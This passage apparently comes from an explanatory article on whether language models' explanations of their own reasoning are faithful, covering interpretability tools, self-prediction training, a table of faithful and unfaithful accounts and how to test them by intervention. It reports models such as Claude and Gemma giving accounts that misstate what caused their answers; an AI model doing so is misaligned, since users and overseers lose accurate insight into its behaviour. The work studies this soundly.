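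Internal evidence did not improve these predictions either. Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described such a connection for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had changed the behaviour. The researchers excluded methods that alter activations, because using them would have been close to running the test instead of predicting its result.

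Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a narrower task, answering yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on planted hints, which were not in the training data. But when Qwen3-8B and a Llama model were trained on the same data about one of the two, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The training had taught general facts about how a model behaves, and there was no sign of privileged self-knowledge.

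### Four combinations

An account can be faithful or unfaithful, and either kind can be easy or hard to make sense of.

| | Easy to make sense of | Hard to make sense of |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Claude's steps for the square root of 0.64 | The attribution graph for 36 + 59 |
| Unfaithful | Claude's account of carrying the 1 | Gemma's account of the random number code |

Gemma's account is confusing because its steps contradict its conclusion. It is also unfaithful because it presents the range as the result of those steps, when the names "max" and "min" had led to the mistake. The attribution graph is the researchers' account, not the model's. Anthropic reports that people need a few hours to understand such a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. Self-explanations that are faithful but difficult to follow are harder to find, perhaps because models learn to explain from text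 that people wrote for one another.

Experiments with people are the best evidence of whether an explanation is easy to understand. Most of the predictors in the studies above were language models, which may be able to use an explanation that confuses people.

To test whether an explanation names the right influences, researchers have to change those influences and run the model many times on each version of the input, because replies can differ by chance. They should also change details that the explanation does not present as influences. Gemma's description of the code used the names "max" and "min" but did not indicate that they had caused its error, so a test of only the stated reasons would have missed the cause.

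This kind of test cannot settle a claim about the steps a model took. Carrying the 1 and combining two parallel calculations both give 95 for 36 + 59 and 96 for 37 + 59, so if the model answers correctly, changing the numbers will not reveal which method it used. If the model wrote the steps before its answer, researchers can alter one and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If it wrote them afterwards, researchers need evidence from inside the network.

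The doctor at the clinic asked only whether the troponin result influenced the assistant's recommendation. Staff could test this themselves by giving the assistant the same patient's record 50 times with a raised troponin result and 50 times with a normal one, and counting how often it recommended a specialist in each set.
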